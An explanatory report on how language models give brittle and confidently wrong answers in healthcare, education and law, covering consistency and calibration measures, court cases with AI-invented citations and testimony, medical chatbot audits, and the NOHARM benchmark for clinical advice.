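# Brittle and confidently wrong AI in healthcare, education and law: how to measure the failures and adapt models to reduce them

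## What brittle and confidently wrong answers are, and what adapting a model means

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request. Products such as ChatGPT run on them, and people now ask these products questions they would once have taken to a doctor, teacher or lawyer. Developers build the models for general use, so the same model can answer questions about a rash or an eviction notice. *A Framework for Situating Innovations, Opportunities, and Challenges in Advancing Vertical Systems* (Verma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists several weaknesses of using such models in healthcare, education and law. This report covers two of them, which are that small variations in the input change the answer and that the models produce inaccurate answers in confident language.

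Healthcare, education and law are sectors, meaning fields of professional practice with their own standards, data and duties. The industry calls a sector a "vertical". Vertical adaptation means changing a general model, or the system around it, to meet the needs of one sector.

### How developers make a model and how people query it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first gather and clean a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed this text to a neural network, a set of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. A text model learns to predict the next word. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little to make the actual next word more likely. After weeks or months of this, developers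 have a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions, since a plausible continuation of one question may be another question.

Pre-training favours the likely continuation of a text whether or not it is true, which is part of the statistical cause of confident errors. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, then ask people to judge its outputs and adjust its weights toward the kind people prefer.

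A user gives the finished model a prompt, which is the text the user types plus any hidden instructions the product adds. The model uses everything in the prompt, including irrelevant words, to compute a probability for each possible next word. The software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned that randomness off wherever the provider allowed it and still saw results vary from run to run. They attribute the remaining variation to factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load.

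A model is also only one part of the system people use. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. A hospital or law firm can often change the system without changing the weights of any model in it.

### Brittle answers and confident errors

An answer is brittle when an irrelevant change to the input changes it. Suppose a patient tells a clinic's chatbot that climbing stairs makes her chest tight, and it tells her to see a doctor today. She sends the message again with two spelling mistakes, and it suggests rest. An automatic marker accepts a pupil's proof, then rejects it after the pupil renames the variable. A tenant in housing court asks a model whether an eviction notice is valid, and the answer reverses when he mentions the rent before the date instead of after it.

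Those examples are invented, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a real one from the transcripts of an experiment. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A single pair cannot show whether the difference came from the wording or from chance variation between runs. To separate the two, researchers use a perturbation test, in which they ask the same question in altered forms that have the same correct answer and count how often the answer changes. They also repeat the unaltered question to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

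A confident error is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt, or with a higher stated confidence than the model's accuracy warrants. For example, a nurse might ask whether a patient on the blood thinner warfarin can take ibuprofen, and the model might reply that the two are safe together, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. A pupil might ask why summers are warm and get a clear but false explanation that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. A man defending himself in court might ask for a precedent and get the name, court and year of a decision that does not exist.

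Researchers call a plausible but false or unsupported statement from a model a hallucination, and the standard example is an invented court case. Not every hallucination is a confident error, since the model may flag the invented case as doubtful. A confident reply can also be badly wrong even though every sentence in it is true, for example if it recommends painkillers but leaves out that the patient needs a scan. This is an error of omission, because the answer lacks advice that the situation required. The reply about ibuprofen is an error of commission, because it gives advice that nobody should have given.

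A wrong answer usually causes harm only if somebody acts on it. Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer that the person should have rejected or checked, and a confident tone encourages it. One participant in the experiment by Bean and colleagues justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Wrong, inconsistent and overconfident

These faults need different measurements and, often, different repairs. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Consistency is how far the answer stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

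The table shows three invented models, each of which answers 100 questions and states a confidence for every answer.

| Model's only fault | Acceptable answers | After a rewording | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong | 40 of 100 | Same answer | 40% |
| Inconsistent | 90 of 100 | Often a different answer, equally acceptable | 90% |
| Overconfident | 90 of 100 | Same answer | 100% |

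The often-wrong model performs poorly, but it warns users that it may be wrong. The inconsistent model might tell one tenant to write to the landlord and another, in the same position, to apply to a tribunal. Both steps are sound, but no legal adviser could justify giving the two tenants different advice. Users cannot tell the overconfident model's ten errors from its ninety good answers. These failures are not fully separate. Where a question has a single right answer, a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once, and a model that always expresses certainty is overconfident only if it sometimes errs.

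Rabanser and colleagues turn the distinction into formulas. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, $p$, and score consistency as $(2p-1)^2$. Over five runs, a model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. For calibration, they group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, average the gaps weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% sure" to every answer has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. So they also measure discrimination, which is whether right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones.

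In tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, calibration had improved noticeably, but consistency and discrimination had improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tasks were web research and simulated customer service, so the trend may not hold for medical or legal advice.

Consistent answers are weak evidence of correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs on about three-quarters of the questions, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Leading models now get over 80% of such questions right, so the 48% figure is out of date, but a model will still repeat a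 wrong answer whenever every run relies on the same misconception. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on reworded questions and found that among small models, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent, while among large models accuracy and consistency rose together.

A high average score can also hide inconsistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests for this with tasks that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It measures whether a model gets a task right consistently, across repeated runs and close variants of the question. Models from more than one provider fail the mug question.

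Models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). If the same pattern holds in clinics and law offices, models will be most overconfident on difficult cases.

### An exam question and a real request

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading models pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, but it also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice. Many of those tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an answer key.

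The gap arises partly from how the questions are prepared. An examiner selects the facts, puts them in order and makes sure that one answer is right. A real request comes from someone who may omit the decisive fact, bury it in a long story or not know what to ask. Written exams also leave out much of the job. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) lists history taking, physical examination and communicating uncertainty among the things that clinical practice requires and such exams do not test.

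*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman of 41 who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, a warning sign of a bleed around the brain. An exam question would have included that detail, but the tool does not prompt her for it and assigns her to routine follow-up. The paper also cites a test on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. As the patient history was cut from complete to 20% complete, the rate at which models identified that a decision was not yet possible rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

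Bean and colleagues ran their experiment with real people instead of the more convenient simulated patients. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios to resolve, and randomly assigned them to use either one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenario in the prompt, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the group without an assigned model did better than they did. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer.

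The models' scores on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these results. A model sometimes scored above 80% on those questions while people using it scored below 20%. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and the study would have to be repeated with current models to show how much of the gap remains.

Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks supply facts an expert has already selected and ordered, as a lawyer does for a client. They add that about three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. People without lawyers omit material facts, bury important ones and misunderstand the law. Lou and Shin argue that the benchmarks therefore measure the upper bound of a model's performance, while claims about access to justice depend on the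 lower bound.

Legal exams are, however, a reasonable first filter for models. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored 28 models and model variants on 861 legal exam questions and 276 tasks drawn from real Chinese judgments. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.817, so exam results account for about two-thirds of the variation between models on the case tasks. But those tasks included a prepared summary of the facts, so the finding applies more to a lawyer with an organised file than to a tenant describing a problem. The automatic scores for case answers also agreed only weakly with practising lawyers' scores.

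In education, exams measure how well a model solves problems, which is a different skill from teaching. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained to be correct will usually give a pupil the full answer, while a good tutor often holds it back and asks a guiding question. The paper cites a benchmark of mathematics tutoring on which solving and teaching scores do not rise and fall together. *TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also treats teaching as an ability separate from problem-solving. In its tests, models taught points from the syllabus of China's college entrance exam to a smaller model that played the student. The best teacher raised the student's mathematics score by 7.63 percentage points, and teaching proved harder in physics and chemistry. Unlike a child, however, a simulated student cannot get bored or discouraged.

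### Fine-tuning, retrieval, abstention and the order of work

*Beyond One-Model-Fits-All* (Ling, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave early reasons why a general model needs adapting: its training text stops at some date, includes little on specialist topics and lacks what institutions keep private. Researchers have repeatedly used three methods to try to fill these gaps.

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiology reports or tutoring dialogues. This changes the model's weights, and so changes its behaviour on every later question.

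Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a set of documents, then has the model answer from the results. The model's weights don't change, so a law firm can add a new statute to the collection without retraining it.

Abstention means declining to answer a question or passing it to a person. The system answers fewer questions in order to be safer, and this works only if it can detect which of its answers are doubtful.

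A team that starts with one of these methods will not know whether it helped. It is better to start by working out how much an error would harm the patient, the pupil or the client, because that determines how good the system has to be. The team then writes a test based on the sector's own standards and repeats it with altered wording and detail. Before choosing where to intervene, the team needs to diagnose the failures, including why the model was confident. The framework of Verma and colleagues sorts the possible places to intervene into four layers, from the underlying model up to its interactions with the user. The team then trains the model on the sector's material, has it retrieve information from the sector's sources, and builds an interface that helps people catch the remaining errors. After that, it runs trials with real users and releases the system in stages, monitoring for new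 failures and adding them to the test.

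## What a confident error costs in a clinic, a classroom and a court

To decide how good a system has to be, a team can list the errors the system might make and note for each who would be hurt, who could notice and how long that could take. The answers differ a lot across the earlier examples. If a nurse gives ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, a pharmacist may catch the error within the hour, or nobody may know until the patient bleeds. A pupil who believes that summers are warm because the Earth is nearer the Sun may lose a mark next month or keep the idea into adulthood. The man with the invented precedent will probably hear about it within weeks or months, since his opponent has good reason to look the case up.

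Law has the best public record of AI errors because opponents check each other's work, judges write down what they find, and many of the decisions are public. Bad medical advice or a wrong explanation of fractions seldom leads to a published ruling, so the records for healthcare and education are much shorter. This difference comes from record-keeping, so it is weak evidence of where errors are most common.

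### The court record since 2023

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, described in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal precedents. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge sanctioned the two lawyers and their firm, both for the mistake and for refusing to correct it. He fined them $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

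Courts had seen such cases before *Mata*. In May 2023, an Australian appeal court rejected fictitious authorities and suspected that a chatbot had produced them. Eight days before the *Mata* ruling, a person without a lawyer who had cited two invented cases in a Maine court lost more than the lawyers in *Mata* did, because the court dismissed the complaint and ordered the person to pay legal fees and costs.

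Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases that July. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* later reported 712, about 90% of them decided in 2025. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill found 2,184 on 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November.

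New cases per quarter seem to be falling, and they are more informative than the total, which can only grow. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. The latest figures are incomplete because some decisions reach the database late. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October and now holds 2,334. If 117 of those belong to the fourth quarter, 2,217 are from before that quarter, so at least 33 earlier decisions were added after 10 October. The third quarter would need another 59 cases to match the second, so late additions could account for much of that drop.

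Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Its researchers gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and measured the percentage of invented citations. The rate had stopped falling consistently from one generation to the next. GPT-5.1, which is no longer a current model, invented citations significantly more often than the best mid-2024 release of GPT-4o.

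The errors may also be getting harder to detect. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and misstatements. A quick search can show that a case does not exist, but somebody has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the point. If models' errors have shifted from invented cases to misrepresented real ones, the number of cases in the database could fall even if errors are as common as before.

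### What the database counts and misses

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, and if the court gave the matter more than a passing mention. An opponent's allegation alone isn't enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He does not try to track every false citation or every use of AI.

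A case therefore appears in the database only if somebody notices the error, the judge chooses to write about it, and the decision is available. The last condition excludes many American cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025), most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw, a leading legal research service. Only one of the 11 opinions in its search came from a state trial court. The database still covers the United States better than other countries because American court information is easier to get.

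The largest gap in the evidence is on advice that never reaches a court. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that an eviction notice is valid and she moves out, no judge will see the error.

### An appeal with invented witnesses

In New Mexico, a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare the main brief in the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that the lawyer gave the program a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". He signed and filed the result without checking it.

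Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the court found testimony in the brief from four witnesses who did not exist, including a police officer. The brief also attributed false testimony to three real people and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. Some of the false testimony hurt the lawyer's own client, Sandoval. The brief claimed that one real witness had said Sandoval threatened him.

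These errors are harder to catch than an invented precedent, because anyone can look up a case name but only someone with the trial record can establish that a witness never testified. The lawyer had the materials but relied on the summary instead.

In September 2026 the court held the lawyer in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board. It also barred him from appearing before it while any disciplinary proceedings continue. He told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake, but the court found that he lacked remorse and concern for his client, Sandoval, whom he had not told about the false material or the contempt proceedings. The court struck out all the briefs and appointed a public defender, so the briefing has to start again. This delays Sandoval's appeal, although he had no part in the error. The justices have not yet ruled on the appeal,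 so whether the episode will affect the outcome is unknown.

### A prosecutor's nonexistent authority

The English case concerns a boy accused of a serious offence at the age of 11. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to charge him, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) takes the chronology from the High Court's judgment. On 21 April 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution. Her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. A chief Crown prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS disclosed the written record on 7 October, five and a half months after the original decision, and the boy's lawyers then found that *R v J* did not exist.

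The prosecutor said she had meant a House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers answered that the propositions she had drawn were not in that case either. According to *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026), the judges called this "unsatisfactory" but said it made no difference to the challenge, which depended on whether the legal principles in the record were wrong, whatever their supposed source. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others.

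The false citation is established, but the judgment does not mention AI or explain where the citation came from. The CPS had, however, admitted in July to putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. The judge in that case also found that the errors had no impact, because they came to light before the hearing.

In both English cases, a lawyer on the other side had the time and skill to look up the authorities, a safeguard the public usually lacks. Even so, this check was impossible until the CPS disclosed its reasons.

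### Who notices and who pays

Opponents often discover the fake citations in a court filing. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, describes a mortgage dispute in which the lender's lawyer found six nonexistent cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's side called them citation or formatting errors, then filed more, and the appeal papers ended up with 23 fake citations.

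Judges can also miss false citations that opposing lawyers fail to catch. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) covers another murder appeal. According to the state's chief justice, the trial judge's order denying a new trial cited at least five nonexistent cases and at least five more that did not support the point they were cited for. The nonexistent cases had first appeared in the prosecutor's brief. The prosecutor took no responsibility for the citations and said that somebody had revised the order she submitted. A judge can reject an invented case in a lawyer's brief, but once the case is in an order, it becomes part of the court's reasons for keeping someone in prison.

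Confident errors also harm people who never used the tool. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a ruling in which a New York judge listed the wasted time and money of the opponent and the court, and the damage to judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. Courts sometimes make the person responsible pay part of the financial cost. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 toward the other side's costs, after three filings with fictitious or inaccurate citations.

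Invented cases also do a lesser harm to later researchers. When judges name these cases to condemn them, the names enter the collections of real judgments. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the research service Lexis is adding a notice to such decisions to warn that they contain unverifiable citations.

A side that files a false citation can still win. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers do, because they were right on the merits. There is strong evidence that AI errors waste time and damage careers, but much weaker evidence that they have changed who won. In the two English cases, the courts found that the errors had not changed the outcome.

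### The missing denominator

Critics of these lists object that a total such as 2,334 doesn't show how common the errors are unless it is compared with the number of filings. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, counts about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or 1 in 42,000. Charlotin himself told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

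The counts in the objection are right, but 1 in 42,000 does not measure how risky the tools are. Most of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI-written filing, and the 955 include only errors that somebody caught and a court recorded. If 1% of the cases included a filing written with AI, the rate among them would be about 1 in 420. If courts also recorded only one error in ten, it would be about 1 in 42. Both assumptions are invented, and nobody has good numbers to replace them.

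Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classed 64% of his 100 British entries as involving people without lawyers, and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. Lee warns against concluding that people without lawyers are more careless, since the figures describe only his collection, which includes suspected and disputed cases. People without lawyers might use chatbots more, or have opponents who check more closely.

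A list of incidents is still useful to a team building a legal tool because it shows which errors happen, how people miss them and how courts respond. The team can turn each type of error into a test case. To learn how often its own system makes these errors, the team has to run the system on a known number of questions and count the errors.

### Harm from medical advice

In healthcare, by contrast, researchers can measure a chatbot's error rate by asking it a fixed set of questions, but they rarely find out what happened to the people who followed its advice.

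*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic, for three months. Nobody noticed the mistake until it had made him seriously ill. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and developed hallucinations. He recovered after three weeks there.

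The doctors never saw the man's conversation, so they could not tell what answer he had received or whether he had misread it. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, without a specific health warning. Bromide is a reasonable substitute in some cleaning products, so the man may have received an answer that was correct for cleaning but not for the use he had in mind.

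Audits of chatbots avoid this uncertainty by recording every answer. *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller and colleagues, 2026) tested five consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek) with 50 questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated each of the 250 answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic, according to whether it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm. About half were problematic to some degree, and about a fifth were highly problematic. The chatbots sounded confident and almost never declined to answer.

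Those proportions don't measure how often models get everyday health questions wrong, because the researchers chose topics where misinformation is common and worded questions to draw it out. They also collected the answers in February 2025, from models that are now old. A problematic answer does not necessarily lead to injury, since the reader may ignore it, ask a pharmacist or get better anyway.

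To show that a chatbot harmed a patient, a researcher would have to know what the patient would have done without it. A chatbot that misses half of all emergencies hurts someone who would have called an ambulance, but may help someone who would have stayed in bed. The experiment by Bean and colleagues had a comparison group that was not assigned a model, but the participants worked through written scenarios rather than illnesses of their own. NOHARM, a test of models' medical advice, includes a comparison with doing nothing.

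Errors of omission are the least likely to appear in any record. If a chatbot fails to mention that a sudden, severe headache needs a scan, and the patient later dies of a brain bleed, the death certificate will list the bleed as the cause. The family may never know about the conversation, and a doctor who knows about it may see only that the patient came in late.

### Wrong feedback from a tutor

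A pupil will struggle to notice a chatbot tutor's mistake because they are still learning the material. The teacher may see the error later in a test, but it will look like any other misunderstanding, and the teacher has no reason to suspect the chatbot unless the pupil mentions it.

Mistakes of this kind were common in early systems. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills*, checked the model's help before relying on it and found that it failed on 32% of problems. They cut this to nearly zero in algebra and 13% in statistics by having the model solve each problem several times and keeping the most common answer. The main result was favourable, and current models are far better at school mathematics. But the researchers found these errors by checking, and a child working alone at home would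 have had nobody to check the help.

Older research suggests that students can learn an error if nobody corrects it. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, gave students a multiple-choice test without telling them which answers were right. On a later test with open questions, the students remembered more correct answers than they would have without the first test, but they also repeated some of the wrong options as facts. An AI tutor that presents a wrong answer as correct might have a stronger effect because it appears to be an authority, though this is an inference from a study that didn't involve AI. To test it directly, researchers could plant known errors in a tutor's feedback, count how many the pupils report, and examine the pupils some weeks later without the tutor.

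An AI tutor can also set a pupil back without making any mistakes. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils who had practised with an unrestricted AI tutor did worse on a later exam taken without it, so counting only the tutor's wrong answers would miss some of the harm.

### Comparing the sectors

Risks within a sector can differ greatly depending on who receives the answer, so the table separates people who use a model on their own from professionals who use it in their work. Its entries are judgements based on the cases above and on ordinary professional practice. Liability rules differ between countries.

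| Who receives the answer | Can they check it? | Who else might notice, and when | Can the error be undone? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient at home | Rarely | A clinician, after symptoms get worse | Sometimes not | Largely unsettled |
| Doctor or nurse | Yes, against records, guidelines and tests | A colleague or pharmacist, often before treatment | Yes before treatment, sometimes not after | The clinician and the employer |
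| Pupil working alone | Yes, in a textbook, but with little reason to look | A teacher at the next test, or nobody | Usually, by reteaching | In practice, nobody |
| Teacher marking work | Yes, by marking it again | A pupil or parent who questions the mark | Usually, unless a place at a school or university depended on it | The teacher and the school |
| Lawyer | Yes, though facts take longer than citations | The opponent or judge, within weeks or months | Often, at the cost of delay | The lawyer who signed |
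| Person without a lawyer | Yes, if they know where to look | The opponent or judge, if the matter reaches court | Not always, for example after a missed deadline | The person who filed |

The person held liable for an AI error is often not the person it harms. The New Mexico lawyer paid the fine, but his client has to wait for a new appeal. Liability gives professionals a reason to check a model's answers, because a lawyer who files an invented case can lose money and their reputation. The patient at home has an even stronger reason to get the answer right but lacks the training to check it. The company that could improve the model may never hear about the error.

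A team can use the table to set different standards for the same model. A hospital might accept an occasional mistake from a tool that drafts letters for a doctor to read and sign, provided the doctor has time to read them. It should accept far fewer mistakes from a tool that tells patients at home whether they need to come in. Above all, it should check for emergencies that the tool classifies as minor, because those patients will stay at home.

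## Writing a test from the sector's own standards

A hospital can't use a licensing exam to find out how often a triage tool classifies an emergency as minor. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports another objection from computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues, who argue that tests based on physicians' knowledge leave out what nurses and other staff know.

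A better test starts from requests that people in the sector actually make. Experts then write down what a good answer would contain and how much harm each mistake could do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) did this for medical advice in *First, do NOHARM*, and much of their method carries over to law and education. They revised the test, NOHARM, in 2026, and the results below come from the revision unless noted.

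### From a doctor's question to a test case

NOHARM's cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the patient's records. The researchers collected 4,356 of these from 2023 and 2024 and picked ten specialties that doctors often consult. Three physicians read random samples and found 149 candidate questions that mattered clinically and contained enough detail to answer.

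Physicians then changed details in each case that did not affect the advice, such as the exact age or laboratory values, until nobody could trace the case to a patient. Specialists reviewed the cases along with the recommended answers and made minor changes to 61% of them, such as adding a missing detail or an acceptable alternative treatment. A case went into the test only if every specialist assigned to it approved. This left 100 cases, ten per specialty.

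One concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks, she wants to continue, and her doctor asks whether she can. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, speaking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead cautiously, with extra drugs to prevent another reaction. The researchers present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one.

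Each of these replies contains several actions, so they can't be marked against a single correct answer. The researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on every case and got 17,278. Merging duplicates left 4,249 possible actions, and physicians checked that each was plausible. The bad options let the test detect harmful advice as well as missing advice. A team copying this step should also ask its experts to add options, since all eight models may overlook the same thing.

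Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action. They used a 9-point scale that combines an established method for judging whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms with the World Health Organization's definitions of severity. A rating of 7 to 9 means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 1 to 3 means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 mark uncertain cases. Ratings of 3 and 7 stand for mild harm, 2 and 8 for moderate harm, and 1 and 9 for severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe, and otherwise drops to moderate.

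For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a 3-point range 95.5% of the time. This standard is looser than it sounds, because it counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement even though they run from mild to severe harm. The ratings were identical or nearly identical 84% of the time.

### Turning the ratings into a score

The model under test writes its advice as ordinary text. An AI grader lists the actions in the text and matches them to the rated actions, then a second model corrects the matches. Each rated action then counts as fully, partly or not addressed. The right drug at the wrong dose, for example, gets half credit.

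The main score combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. Recall, $R$, is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. Both weight a mild harm as 1, a moderate harm as 8 and a severe harm as 24, and the final score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a patient has a sudden, severe headache. The experts rate an immediate scan 9 and two pieces of follow-up advice 7. A model gives both pieces of advice, leaves out the scan and recommends nothing harmful. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 2 out of 26, so it scores 14%, compared with 80% without the weights.

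Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable when the weights changed slightly. That is a sensible reason for a leaderboard, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A hospital might prefer their simpler measure, the share of cases in which the advice contains at least one severe error.

### What NOHARM found

Advice from the 20 general models and 4 clinical AI tools had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The figure was 37% for a control that always recommended doing nothing, so every system did better than no advice. For most of these patients, however, the realistic alternative was a specialist's advice, because their doctors had already written to one.

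Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors, and their share was larger for weaker models. A doctor checking an answer line by line would not catch them.

The first version of the study, which covered 31 models, had similar results. Responses had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and omissions caused 76.6% of severe errors. It also compared NOHARM with existing benchmarks. The two best predictors of a model's safety score were a set of graduate-level science questions and a ranking based on users' preferences, but each accounted for only about 40% of the variation between models. A licensing-style medical exam did not significantly predict safety.

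Clinical tools that retrieve medical sources before answering outperformed the general models. Retrieval may be only part of the reason. The general models did best only when told to give complete answers, while several clinical tools did better without that instruction, probably because their makers had already built in similar ones.

The researchers also tested for brittleness. For each case, specialists chose ten alterations, such as an extra item of medical history, that changed how the case read but not what the doctor should do, giving 1,000 variants in total. A system's worst score fell as it faced more versions of the same case, and clinical tools were more robust than general models. Some of this fall is inevitable because answers vary by chance, and adding more scores can lower the minimum but never raise it. The difference between clinical tools and general models is therefore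 better evidence about brittleness than the fall itself.

Having one model review another's advice sometimes reduced errors. In the first version of the study, the odds of reaching the top quarter for safety were 5.9 times as high for combinations of models as for single models. But in a later version, combinations helped only when a strong model made the final revision, and a badly chosen combination could make the advice worse. Models reviewing a different model's answer did 2.6 percentage points better on average than models reviewing their own, perhaps because different models make different mistakes.

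Finally, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two they could use only conventional resources such as internet search, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything, including commercial clinical AI. The researchers varied the order and compared each physician's plans across the three conditions, so the result does not reflect better doctors choosing to use AI. Access to AI significantly improved the plans.

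But many physicians made little use of the assistant. When they wrote to it, they sent 1.8 messages on average, and those who sent more did not score higher. They also left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the assistant. The study graded written plans, not patient outcomes, and some physicians may have left out suggestions they considered too obvious to write down.

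### What the scores leave out

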